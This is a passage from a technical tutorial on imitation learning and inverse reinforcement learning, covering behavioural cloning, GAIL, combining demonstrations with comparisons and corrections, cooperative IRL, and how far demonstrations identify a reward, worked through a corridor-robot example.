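4. Draw a line from the current point to the new counts and move to the point on it that is closest to the expert's counts. Go back to step 2 unless the remaining distance is small.

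Each point on the line represents a mixture of policies. At the start of each episode, the learner picks one policy at random, with fixed probabilities, and follows it to the end.

The demonstrator is the noisy robot from the maximum entropy example, and the two features are time on the left end and time on the charger. When the robot starts from square 1, its counts are 1.9 and 5.6.

| Round | Weights tried (left end, charger) | Best policy for them | Its counts | Distance left |
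|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | Always left | (10, 0) | 9.85 |
| 1 | (−8.1, 5.6) | Always right | (1, 8.1) | 1.26 |
| 2 | (−0.84, −0.93) | Back and forth between squares 1 and 2 | (5.3, 0) | 1.12 |
| 3 | (−1.05, −0.40) | To square 2, then back and forth between 2 and 3 | (1, 4.3) | 0.40 |
| 4 | (−0.26, 0.30) | Always right | (1, 8.1) | 0.13 |

After four rounds, the mixture picks about half the time the policy that always goes right, and its counts are 2.0 and 5.65. Under the true reward it earns 5.65 and the demonstrator earns 5.6. The difference of 0.05 is well within the guaranteed limit of 0.13.

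In rounds 2 and 3 the weights penalise the charger, which would be absurd if they described what the robot wants. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests reading them instead as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies found so far. On this reading, the negative weights in round 2 mean only that the current mixture spends too long at both ends.

Abbeel and Ng also tested apprenticeship learning on a simulated motorway. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the learner imitated all five. When the style was to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator scored 0.117 on the collision feature and the learner scored 0.133.

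### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning needs no features, planning or practice in the environment. The learner fits a policy by supervised learning, with each demonstrated state as an input and the expert's action as its label, usually by maximising the sum of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the demonstrations. ALVINN, a 1988 neural network with only five hidden units, learned to steer a vehicle from camera images this way, and Osa and colleagues report that it drove across North America. Much later, DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating replays of human StarCraft II games.

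A good driver stays in the lane, so the demonstrations contain hardly any examples of how to get back into it. A cloned driver that drifts a little sees the road from an unfamiliar angle, makes a bigger mistake and drifts further. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability 0.001 per step and, from its first mistake on, loses 1 on every step. Over 100 steps it loses 4.9 on average, and over 200 steps 18.8. If it lost 1 only on the steps where it made a mistake, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

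Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) addressed this with the DAgger algorithm in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner is trained again with these answers added to the data. A learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states it visits itself loses at most $uT\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, where $u$ is the most it can lose from one wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. With $u=3$, the clone's 4.9 becomes at most 0.3. But the expert has to answer questions throughout training, which is often impractical.

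Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that cloning can often avoid the quadratic loss without any such help. The reason is easiest to see when the expert and all the candidate policies are deterministic, the expert's policy is among the candidates, and the learner sees everything the expert sees. A candidate that leaves the expert's path in 5% of episodes has only a 0.6% chance of agreeing with the expert throughout 100 demonstrations, whether an episode lasts ten steps or ten thousand. The expected loss is therefore of the order of

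$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is here the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $n$ the number of demonstrations. If the agent can earn reward at every step, $R$ grows in proportion to the length of the task, and so does the loss. Quadratic growth can return if the learner fits a separate policy to each time step, or if the expert's own choices are random. In tests on a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, longer tasks did not increase the loss, once Foster and colleagues had scaled the total reward to be the same at every length.

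Imitation is harder for robots because a cloned steering angle never exactly equals the expert's, so the learner leaves the path on the first step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if the learned policy is simple, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert and the physical system are smooth and stable. More complex policies can help. Many robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict several actions at once. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), chunking helps because the policy chooses most actions from an earlier state, whereas the error of a policy that looks only at the current state can double at every step.

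### Matching where the expert goes

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, noted that researchers often judge IRL algorithms by the behaviour they produce, and asked "why, then, must we learn a cost function" (a cost is a reward with its sign reversed). Their argument uses a policy's occupancy measure, which is the discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action:

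$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_t\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

Ho and Ermon proved that if a learner runs maximum causal entropy IRL with no restriction on the reward, and then plans with the reward it finds, its policy has the same occupancy measure as the expert's. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so this policy is the expert's. IRL adjusts the reward until the two occupancy measures agree, so a learner that can match them directly does not need the reward.

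An exact match would be useless with real data, because a few demonstrations in a large environment leave most combinations of state and action unvisited, and the learner would have to avoid all of them. GAIL instead rewards the learner, as adversarial IRL does, when a discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. The discriminator is a neural network, which tends to give similar situations similar scores, so the learner gets credit for behaviour that resembles the expert's. A learner that drifts out of the lane also gets a low score for being there, so it learns to return. A behavioural clone can't learn this because it doesn't act in the environment during training.

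Ho and Ermon compared the methods on nine simulated control tasks. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. When controlling a humanoid body, it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got past 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, Reacher. GAIL's main drawback was that it needed about as much time in the environment as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

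### Outdoing the teacher

The feature-matching bound keeps the learner's value close to the expert's, so the learner can't do much worse or much better. Syed and Schapire pointed this out in 2007 in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. In the corridor, the learner's mixture earns only 5.65 because it matches a demonstrator who earns 5.6, even though one policy in the mixture, always going right, earns 8.1.

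Syed and Schapire's solution is to tell the learner which features are good. It then looks for the mixture of policies $\psi$ with the largest guaranteed gain over the expert:

$$\max_{\psi}\ \min_{w\ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i=1}\ w\cdot(\mu(\psi)-\mu_E)$$

Suppose the robot's designer knows that neither end of the corridor is bad. The best mixture then always goes right in 80% of episodes and always goes left in the other 20%. Its feature counts are 2.8 and 6.5, each 0.89 higher than the demonstrator's, so the apprentice does better whatever the weights are. But this relies on the designer's knowledge of the features' signs, which the demonstrations did not supply. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a learner always needs some additional signal to outperform its expert.

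That claim is too strong if the expert's mistakes are random. The noisy robot steps right more often than left on every square, so a clone that always takes the more frequent action goes right everywhere and collects 8.1, as much as the learner that recovered the reward. *Transcendence* (2024) proves more generally that a model that reproduces an even mixture of experts cannot beat the best of them, but one that favours the most common answer sometimes can, because it in effect takes a majority vote. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that this works as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated. If most of the demonstrators make the same mistake, a model that follows the majority will copy it.

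### New surroundings and missing features

A cloned policy fails when the technician reverses the robot's motor, but a feature-matching learner can replan. It can still achieve feature counts of 1.9 and 5.6, so the bound still holds.

The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes so that no policy can match the expert's counts. A flawless demonstrator in the three-square corridor has counts of 1 on the left end and 8.1 on the charger. In the corridor with two extra squares, no policy that starts from the left end can get a count above 6.6 on the charger. The closest match is still to walk to the charger, which is wrong if the left end's reward is 0.8. But a learner that infers a reward cannot determine the left end's reward from the demonstrations either. Reward inference has a real advantage only when the researcher knows something about the form of the reward, as Fu and colleagues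 did with their disabled ant.

The bound also covers only the part of the reward that the features measure. Suppose the true reward contains an extra term, of magnitude up to 0.1 per step, that no feature captures. With a discount factor of 0.9, that term can change each policy's total by up to 1, so the gap between learner and expert can widen by up to 2. Badly chosen features can do even more harm. In Ho and Ermon's tests, two feature-matching methods did worse than random actions on a simulated ant. GAIL avoids the choice of features but needs more interaction with the environment.

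### Recent comparisons with reward inference

Imitation and reward inference are closely related in theory. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that cloning by maximum likelihood is equivalent to entropy-regularised IRL in which each candidate reward is a constant times the logarithm of a candidate policy. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that supervised fine-tuning of language models, which is cloning applied to written answers, is a special case of inverse Q-learning, an IRL method. They then used the fine-tuned model to compute a reward for each word or word fragment, and further training with these rewards improved the model's scores on instruction-following benchmarks.

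Whether cloning or adversarial imitation works better in practice depends on whether the set of plausible policies or the set of plausible rewards is smaller. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) finds that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the size of the policy set for cloning and the size of the reward set for adversarial imitation. Randomness in the environment favours cloning. If the expert is deterministic but the environment is not, halving the error takes about twice as many demonstrations for cloning and four times as many for adversarial imitation, because adversarial imitation has to estimate how often the expert reaches each state.

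Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, studied a case in which the set of possible rewards is smaller than the set of possible policies. A maths question can have millions of correct written solutions, and a clone has to learn which of them the demonstrator would write. They proved that maximum likelihood can fail here even if there are only a few possible rules for what counts as correct. Their own learner aims to be right as often as the demonstrator, without trying to reproduce the demonstrator's mix of answers. If the demonstrator is always right, the learner's error rate shrinks in proportion to $\log|\mathcal R|/m$, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of possible rules and $m$ is the number of demonstrated answers, regardless of how many correct solutions each question has. This is good support for apprenticeship learning, because the guarantee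 is only about performance.

Experiments give a mixed picture. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares cloning with IQ-Learn, which learns soft Q-values from which one can compute a reward, and DAIL, an adversarial imitation method. These are the average returns over four random seeds:

| Task | Cloning | IQ-Learn | DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.23 | −0.32 | 0.88 |
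| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.02 | 1.72 |
| Walker2d | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

IQ-Learn did worse than cloning on three tasks and about the same on the fourth, while DAIL was far ahead on all of them.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares adversarial IRL with supervised fine-tuning for teaching language models to solve reasoning problems from the same demonstrations. IRL produced more correct answers in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, but this counts the best of several versions of the reward for each combination, which favours IRL.

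In robotics, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that methods using recorded human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not. It also warns that a policy that accurately predicts the expert's actions can still fail when run if the demonstrations do not cover the states it encounters.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) nevertheless prefers IRL to cloning because cloning's loss grows with the square of the task's length and because a reward can guide the learner in states it has never seen. Foster and colleagues' result weakens the first reason, particularly for a written answer graded once at the end, since the total reward does not grow with the length of the answer. The second reason holds only if the inferred reward is also right in the unseen states, and the learner has no demonstrations from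 those states to check it against.

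## The case for adding other evidence from people

A careful driver never shows a learner how much worse it is to hit a cyclist than to scrape a kerb, because the driver does neither. But the driver could immediately say which is worse if asked. People can also compare, correct, rate, explain and teach, and all of this depends on the same reward as their demonstrations. On the third view of demonstrations, the learner should combine whatever evidence it can get.

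### One posterior for all the evidence

Bayesian IRL already contains the method. Suppose the learner has data sets $D_1,\dots,D_M$, one for each kind of signal. If the signals are independent of each other once the reward is fixed, then

$$P(R\mid D_1,\dots,D_M)\ \propto\ P(R)\prod_{m=1}^{M}P(D_m\mid R)$$

Each factor is the probability that a person with the reward $R$ would have produced those data. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave a general recipe for these factors. The learner treats each signal as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal C$ and matches every option to a trajectory $\psi(c)$, whose total reward under $R$ is $G_R(\psi(c))$. The person chooses better options more often, as a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator does:

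$$P(c\mid R)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,G_R(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}\exp\big(\beta\,G_R(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

A person comparing trajectories chooses between the two on the screen, while a person giving a demonstration chooses from all the trajectories they could have shown. A person with an off switch chooses between pressing it, which makes the robot stand still, and letting the robot carry on.

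The two flawless robots from the three-square corridor have the rewards $(0,0,1)$ and $(0.8,0,1)$. Both always go right, so a learner that starts by giving each reward a 50% probability still does so after any number of demonstrations. The learner now shows the robot's owner two trajectories from square 1. In A, the robot stays at the left end forever. In B, it walks to the charger and then steps back and forth between squares 2 and 3.

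| Reward | Total for A | Total for B | Chance that the owner prefers B ($\beta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0,1)$ | 0 | 4.3 | 99% |
| $(0.8,0,1)$ | 8 | 5.1 | 5% |

If the owner prefers B, the probability of $(0,0,1)$ rises from 50% to 95%. Neither robot would choose A or B in this corridor, so no demonstration there could have shown which is better.

The calculation is simpler when people never make mistakes, because the learner can rule out any reward that is inconsistent with a signal. If several rewards remain, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) suggests picking the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. In the corridor with two extra squares, walking to the charger loses at most 0.6 under either reward, while staying at the left end could lose 6.6. By this rule, a learner that could not ask the owner anything should walk.

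### How far comparisons determine the reward

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what would remain unknown after unlimited comparisons if the reward can depend on the state, the action and the next state. "Noisy" means the person follows the formula above with a known $\beta$.

| What the person compares | What stays unknown |
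|---|---|
| Whole trajectories, with noise | Potential-based shaping, with the same potential at every starting state |
| Fragments of any length, with noise | Nothing |
| Whole trajectories, without noise | At least the same shaping, and the scale of the reward |
| Gambles between whole trajectories, without noise | The same shaping, and the scale of the reward |

In every case, comparisons also leave open the rewards for transitions the robot can never make.

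The simplest leftover shaping is a constant. Adding 5 to the reward of every square adds 50 to the discounted return of every endless trajectory, so their ranking stays the same. A learner used only for planning can ignore shaping. But the rewards for impossible transitions can cause problems later if the learner moves to an environment where those transitions are possible.

Noisy answers are more informative than perfect ones because the error rate shows how close two trajectories are in value. The learner gets only a ranking from perfect answers. Suppose it knows that the owner prefers the charger to the middle square and the middle square to the left end. If the floor is slippery, it may have to choose between reaching the middle square for certain and an even chance of reaching the charger or the left end, and it cannot tell from the ranking which is better. The extra information from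 noise depends on people making mistakes exactly as the formula assumes, and on asking them the same questions many times.

Whole trajectories are also harder to learn from when data is limited, as it is in practice, because each judgment covers hundreds of steps and the learner has to work out which of them mattered. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that shorter segments make this easier. Rankings provide more comparisons for the same viewing time, since an ordering of five trajectories contains ten. For language models, where people compare answers to the same question, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* points out that the reward is unique only if the learner already knows it for one reference answer. Economists use an anchor action for the same purpose.

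### Corrections, stops and failed attempts

A person who pushes a robot arm away from a vase changes one point of its path. In Jeon and colleagues' account, the learner smoothly adjusts the rest of the planned path to fit and infers that the result is better than the paths other pushes would have produced. It therefore learns about the places where the paths differ. In their example of a robot crossing a room with a rug, the correction shows that the rug is bad but not that the goal is good, because all the possible corrected paths end at the goal.

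Stopping the robot is quicker but less informative. Suppose the owner switches it off on square 2, just before it would have walked to square 3 and stayed there. Standing still is worth $10r_2$ from then on, and continuing would have been worth $r_2+9r_3$, so the learner infers that $r_2\ge r_3$. It learns nothing about square 1 or about what the robot should have done instead. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that a stop can constrain only the rewards of features that occur on the interrupted trajectory.

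People can also demonstrate what not to do, but the learner needs to know what they count as failure. Suppose the owner shows the robot waiting at the left end and calls it a failure. If "failure" means only that walking to the charger is better, the demonstration does not separate the two candidate rewards, because walking earns more under both (8.1 to 0 and 8.9 to 8). If it means a total below 4, the demonstration rules out $(0.8,0,1)$, under which waiting earns 8. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) also uses thresholds to interpret ratings. It assumes that a person's grade depends, with some noise, on which of several thresholds the trajectory's total reward passes, and it estimates the thresholds from the data.

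### Goals in words and numbers

An instruction such as "avoid the rug" applies even in rooms where nobody has given a demonstration. But it rarely specifies how long a detour is worthwhile, and the robot must know which paths count as avoiding the rug. Taking an instruction literally can also lead to mistakes. A robot that never moves obeys "do not go into the water", but Jeon and colleagues argue that a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. A learner can rule out this reading by considering what instructions the person could have given instead. A later section covers task specifications in formal logic.

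A handwritten reward function is also evidence of what its designer wants. The designer chose numbers that worked in the situations they had in mind, and those numbers may be wrong elsewhere. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compared two ways of writing rewards, using 30 online participants and a robot on five small maps. Participants wrote either one reward for all the maps or a separate one for each. The learner combined the separate rewards by multiplying their likelihoods to infer a single underlying reward. Separate rewards took less time to write and led to smaller losses on 100 new maps, and participants rated the process 5.49 out of 7 for ease, against 2.35 for writing a single reward. The participants were reproducing a path that the researchers had chosen, so the experiment did not test how well people can put their own aims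 into numbers.

### Choosing what to show

How useful each kind of feedback is depends on how much of it the learner can get. Larian and colleagues compared feedback from a perfect teacher on a small grid. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, because each demonstration implies that the chosen path is better than many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set and stops left the largest. In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues, a learner that chose its own questions also did best by asking for demonstrations first and comparisons later.

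Adding more kinds of feedback does not always help. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces ambiguity if each can rule out rewards that the other cannot, but within one environment most sources leave similar ambiguities. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback of every kind can leave the reward uncertain if it all comes from one environment. Changing the environment can help more than changing the kind of feedback. For example, one demonstration from the left end of the longer corridor would distinguish $(0,0,1)$ from $(0.8,0,1)$.

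Larian and colleagues' teaching algorithm picks the most informative environments first and then the most informative feedback within them. On grid maps that the learner had not seen, rewards taught this way worked as well as the true reward, while rewards taught with the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did clearly worse. The teacher never made a mistake and knew the true reward exactly, so a person still working out what they want could not follow this procedure.

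### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary IRL assumes that demonstrators act as if nobody were learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) instead models the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions. Only the human knows the parameter $\theta$. The robot starts with a prior over $\theta$ and updates it as it watches the human.

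The robot maximizes the human's reward, so a robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns to make coffee for the owner rather than to want coffee for itself. Both earn more reward when the robot knows more about the reward parameters $\theta$, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn.

Planning for two players with different private information is extremely hard in general, but here the only private information is $\theta$, so the problem can be recast as planning by a hypothetical coordinator who sees everything except $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible $\theta$, then observes the human's action and updates a belief about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule. The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state consists of the world state and $\theta$, so it has $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$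 hidden states, where $S$ is the set of world states and $\Theta$ the set of possible parameters. The robot can therefore act optimally using only the current world state and its belief about $\theta$.

With three human actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, the coordinator still has $3^{10}=59{,}049$ rules to choose from at every step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows $\theta$. Their method also works for humans who are not fully rational.

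Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that acting optimally alone is not always the best way to teach. In their example, the human and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and to the robot every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

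A human who ignores the robot makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this will respond to two staples with 90 more, and to one of each with 50 of each. Suppose that $\theta=0.49$:

| Human makes | Human's items are worth | Robot makes | Robot's items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
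| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains about 4 overall. By the same reasoning, the human does best to choose one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that knows the human reasons this way still has no reason to change its responses, so the two strategies are in equilibrium.

The gain can be much larger in longer tasks. Hadfield-Menell's thesis reports a simulation in which a robot ran maximum entropy IRL on one demonstration and then moved around a grid on its own. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator also visited other rewarding places. With three reward features, the robot's average loss was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after teaching ones. With ten features, it was 16.1 and 4.3. If real users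 teach in this way, a learner that models them as simply maximising reward is using the wrong model.

Researchers have since applied the idea to larger problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant to help a person build a structure in a Minecraft-like world when only the person knows the plan. A neural network predicts the rewards and the person's next actions, and a tree search uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions. This method produced much more helpful assistants than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

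### From recorded gameplay to preferences

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) combined demonstrations with preferences in Bleeding Edge, a commercial team combat game. At the start of a match, players cross an island to one of three pads that launch them into the main area. The researchers wanted an agent that always used the same pad. More recordings of ordinary play would not have taught the agent to do this, because human players use all three.

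The researchers first trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of human play from the screen images alone. It reached one of three pads in 56% of attempts, while random actions never reached any. Further training on 300 successful crossings raised this to 89%, split fairly evenly among the pads. The researchers then recorded the agent's attempts and ranked them by a fixed rule that placed reaching a chosen pad above reaching another, reaching any pad above reaching none, and faster attempts above slower ones. A reward model built on the agent's network predicted more than 90% of these preferences correctly after about 100 comparisons, which the researchers estimated a person could label in less than an hour. Reinforcement learning with this reward then produced an agent that consistently used the chosen pad.

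The agent learned how to cross the island from demonstrations and where to go from preferences. But the preferences came from a rule, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with people who change their minds or overlook things. The agent also learned in stages, and the demonstrations did not directly influence the reward.

MAVRL (Baur et al., 2026) instead infers one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together. One neural network estimates the reward and its uncertainty for each state and action, and another estimates the Q-values, so the learner need not solve the whole planning problem for every candidate reward. On small grids, MAVRL was about 30 times faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo. The scores below are for policies trained on the inferred rewards, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores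 about 100.

| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

The combination performed best on all three grids, but demonstrations alone did better in Lunar Lander. The combined learner in the last column also had an advantage, because it received all the feedback that the others received separately. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total amount of feedback, one informative signal often beat a mixture on the grids, while mixtures matched or beat the best single signal on the control tasks.

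### A model of the human for every signal

Every factor in the combined posterior relies on an assumption about how people behave, so a learner that uses four more signals has at least four more assumptions that could be wrong. Jeon and colleagues themselves warn that with a bad enough model of the human, the robot could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

A learner can infer the wrong reward from even a simple comparison. Suppose the owner watches two short clips, one of the robot stepping from square 1 to square 2 and one of it stepping back. The true reward is $(0,0,1)$, so both clips have a total reward of zero, but the owner prefers the first because the robot is heading for the charger. A learner that assumes people compare total rewards infers that $r_1+0.9r_2 > r_2+0.9r_1$, and therefore that the left end has a higher reward than the middle. This mistake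 is realistic because people seem to judge clips differently from how the learner assumes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 finding by Knox and colleagues that people's choices depend less on the rewards collected than on regret, the value lost through poor decisions. Here, stepping back has a regret of 1.71 and stepping forward has none. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) adds that comparisons determine the reward better under the regret model.

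Learning from comparisons and learning only from demonstrations both require a model of the human, but the model for demonstrations is harder to get right. The learner has to guess which alternatives the person considered and how well the person could have carried out each one. In a comparison, the learner picks the options itself.

Other signals can also make up for a bad model of one of them. Baur and colleagues gave their learner a wrong model of one signal at a time, for example by making the simulated people less reliable than it assumed. These are the shares of its original score that it kept on two of the grids:

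| Signal with the wrong model | Cliff, alone | Cliff, with the other three | Sparse, alone | Sparse, with the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% | 90% | 25% | 90% |
| Ratings | 72% | 100% | 51% | 100% |
| Stops | 35% | 100% | 22% | 90% |
| Demonstrations | 19% | 38% | 10% | 50% |

The wrong model of demonstrations did the most damage, even though the learner had only one demonstration on each grid. This is a good reason not to rely on demonstrations alone, but it also shows that adding good evidence does not fully make up for a bad model. All the feedback was simulated, and Baur and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

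Teaching depends even more on the model, because the robot has to interpret the human's actions as the human intends. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot should infer from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what they would have done with other goals. In a simple choice problem in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, a human and a robot who agree on a code can learn as fast as possible, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the human's actions differently.

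The combined formula is also vulnerable to mistakes that several signals share. If a person never notices the rug, their demonstrations, comparisons and ratings will all suggest that the rug does not matter, and the formula will count these as independent evidence. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) partly addresses this problem by giving each feature its own $\beta$ in each question. The robot sets this $\beta$ to zero for features it thinks the person will ignore, so the answer does not count as evidence about them. The robot still has to guess correctly what the person will pay attention to.

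## How much of the reward perfect behaviour reveals

The learner cannot work out the reward even if its model of the demonstrator is exactly right, it knows the dynamics, and it has unlimited demonstrations. Those demonstrations would reveal the whole policy, because a maximum causal entropy demonstrator takes every action some of the time, and the learner can count how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state.

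### One free number per state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), proved exactly how much is missing. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $u$ that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward function has $\pi$ as its best policy (counting the entropy bonus) and $u$ as its soft value function. It is the one in the formula that Belomestny and colleagues give:

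$$R_u(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+u(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,u(s')$$

To see that this reward works, suppose for a moment that $u$ is the value function. Adding the discounted value of the next state to the reward cancels the last term and leaves $Q(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+u(s)$. The soft value of the state is then

$$\alpha\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)=u(s)+\alpha\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=u(s)$$

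because the probabilities add up to 1. So $u$ solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution, and the resulting policy $\exp((Q-u)/\alpha)$ is $\pi$. No other reward will do, because a demonstrator with policy $\pi$ and value function $u$ must satisfy $\alpha\log\pi=Q-u$, and that equation fixes the reward of every action.

The policy therefore contains no information about the value function. Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ unknown numbers. The policy gives only $k-1$ independent probabilities per state, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, so $n$ numbers are left undetermined. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have since extended identifiability results of this kind to continuous states and actions.

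### Two rewards, one policy

For example, a corridor could have only two squares, with the charger on square 2. The command "left" always puts the robot on square 1, and "right" always puts it on square 2. The discount factor is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 1. One possible reward is 1 for each step on the charger. Another is 0.9 for each "right" command, wherever the robot is.

| | Left, on square 1 | Right, on square 1 | Left, on square 2 | Right, on square 2 |
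|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Command reward | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Under the charger reward, square 2 is worth 1 more than square 1, because the robot collects a reward of 1 there and then has the same options as in square 1. Going right is therefore worth 0.9 more than going left, and the robot goes right with probability $e^{0.9}/(1+e^{0.9})$, or 71%. Under the command reward, the two squares are worth the same, but going right immediately gives 0.9 more reward than going left, so the robot also goes right 71% of the time from either square.

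The value function is 12.4 and 13.4 on the two squares under the charger reward, and 12.4 on both under the command reward. But no amount of watching the robot would show which reward it has. The maximum entropy learner that recovered the three-square robot's reward up to a constant avoided this problem only because its features described squares and not commands.

### Potential-based shaping

The command reward is the charger reward with potential-based shaping added. As in adversarial IRL, shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The potential $\Phi$ is 0 on square 1 and 1 on square 2, so shaping adds 0.9 to the reward for moving from square 1 to square 2, subtracts 1 for moving back, and subtracts 0.1 for a step spent on square 2. These are the differences between the two rows of the table.

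Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because the added terms cancel along any trajectory:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Only the starting state's potential remains, so all trajectories with the same start gain or lose the same amount. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published this result in 1999 as a way to give reinforcement learners hints. If a programmer just rewarded a robot for each step towards the charger, it could collect reward forever by walking back and forth. With shaping, the robot loses the reward it gained when it steps away.

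In IRL the same cancellation makes the reward ambiguous. Kang states that two rewards on states and actions give the same maximum causal entropy policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term averaged over the possible next states. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had proved the corresponding result for discrete choice models in 2002.

Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the next state, which adds a second ambiguity. Suppose the motor is unreliable, so that "right" puts the robot on square 2 half the time and on square 1 otherwise. The reward might be 1 for landing on square 2 only, 1 for landing on square 1 only, or 0.5 for landing on either. All three average 0.5, so the robot behaves the same way under each. If a repair raises the success rate to 90%, the averages become 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and the best behaviour may then differ.

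Skalse and Abate prove that these are the only two ambiguities for both noisy models of the demonstrator, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy. Neither matters in the original environment, because every reward that fits ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. An optimal demonstrator reveals less, because its behaviour shows which policy is best but generally not how the others rank. This is why the owner's comparison could separate $(0,0,1)$ from $(0.8,0,1)$ in the three-square corridor when demonstrations could not.

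### Shaping after the environment changes

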